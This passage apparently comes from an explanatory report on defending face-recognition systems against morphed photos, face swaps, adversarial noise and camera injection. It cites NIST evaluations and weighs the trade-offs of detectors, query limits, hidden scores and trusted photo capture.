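Xception was nearly perfect on one unseen method and close to chance on another. The winner was more consistent, but its equal error rates understate how many morphs it would miss in practical use. With false alarms limited to 1%, it missed 67% of the OpenCV morphs and 84% to 90% of those from Webmorph and the two generators. The test had only 204 genuine photographs, so a 1% limit allowed two false alarms, and these miss rates are rough.

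Detectors that examine a single picture still often have very poor accuracy on unfamiliar morphs, according to Ngan and Grother (2025) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for agencies. Differential detectors, which compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one taken live, are more consistent across morphing methods. They rely on differences in identity instead of the traces that a particular program leaves.

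Ngan presented newer results at a 2026 workshop, which Biometric Update covered in *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. A leading differential detector catches about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs. Face recognisers have become much more accurate over seven years but hardly any better at resisting morphs.

If one traveller in 10,000 used a morph, a million travellers would include 100 morphs. The detector would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 people, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards.

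Adding a morph detector can also weaken protection against other attacks. Ngan and Grother describe an airport gate where the detector causes too many rejections. The agency might compensate by lowering the face matcher's threshold, which lets in more impostors. The lower threshold would also help anyone using noise or a face swap to impersonate someone.

Face-swap detectors look for differences in colour or sharpness around the replaced face, or for flicker between video frames. Tariq and colleagues didn't test their detector on swaps made by unfamiliar programs. Researchers are also trying to build a single detector for both physical and digital attacks. In *UniAttackData+*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a contest for such detectors that drew 137 teams.

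Injection detection checks where the video came from. An app can look for software that imitates a camera, or require the camera to sign each frame cryptographically. If the check works, it blocks both noise and face swaps that an attacker adds after the camera. It can't block a printed patch or a reflection in front of the lens. These checks can also reject honest users with old phones or unusual software. Neither the World Economic Forum study nor Jake Moore's bank test gives an error rate for them.

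### Measures that work against both

A limit on queries hinders attacks that need many of them, such as Square Attack, gradient estimation and fine-tuning a pasted face. It does little against simple pasting or noise that transfers on the first try. At the 13% success rate estimated for random placement in the 2022 contest, five tries would give an attacker roughly a 50% chance against a similar system. A limit can also lock out honest users who match their photographs poorly, perhaps because they have aged, and it lets a malicious stranger lock someone out by failing on purpose.

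Hiding the score and returning only "accept" or "reject" removes the guidance that most query attacks need. Label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack are still possible but need many queries, so hiding scores works best combined with a query limit. Transfer attacks are unaffected. People logging in lose little except a hint that better light might help. Investigators and archivists lose more, because the score helps them tell a strong match from a weak one.

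Rejecting pictures with two faces is a narrower defence. It stops a clear face pasted in the corner if the detector finds both faces, but it does not stop noise, a full face swap or B's features placed directly over A's. It also rejects legitimate selfies that include a friend or a poster of someone in the background, and it would make a celebrity recognition service useless for group photographs.

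A search of the whole gallery can reveal a picture that matches two people. According to Biometric Update, early results suggest that this could flag morphs when people renew their passports. It should also catch some noise attacks, if the altered photograph must match the applicant's old one and also resemble someone else's. Twins and lookalikes would face extra questions. A fingerprint or iris check helps against both kinds of attack because altering a face doesn't change a fingerprint or iris, but it requires more equipment and collects more personal data from every user.

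Trusted capture addresses the largest range of attacks on document photographs. If an official takes the picture and sends it directly to the system, the applicant has no file to alter by adding noise, pasting in a face or blending in a friend's face. Ngan and Grother write that it can significantly reduce the threat from morphs. Someone could still wear make-up or a prosthetic, although the official might notice. The drawback is that every applicant has to travel to an office instead of sending a photograph from home.
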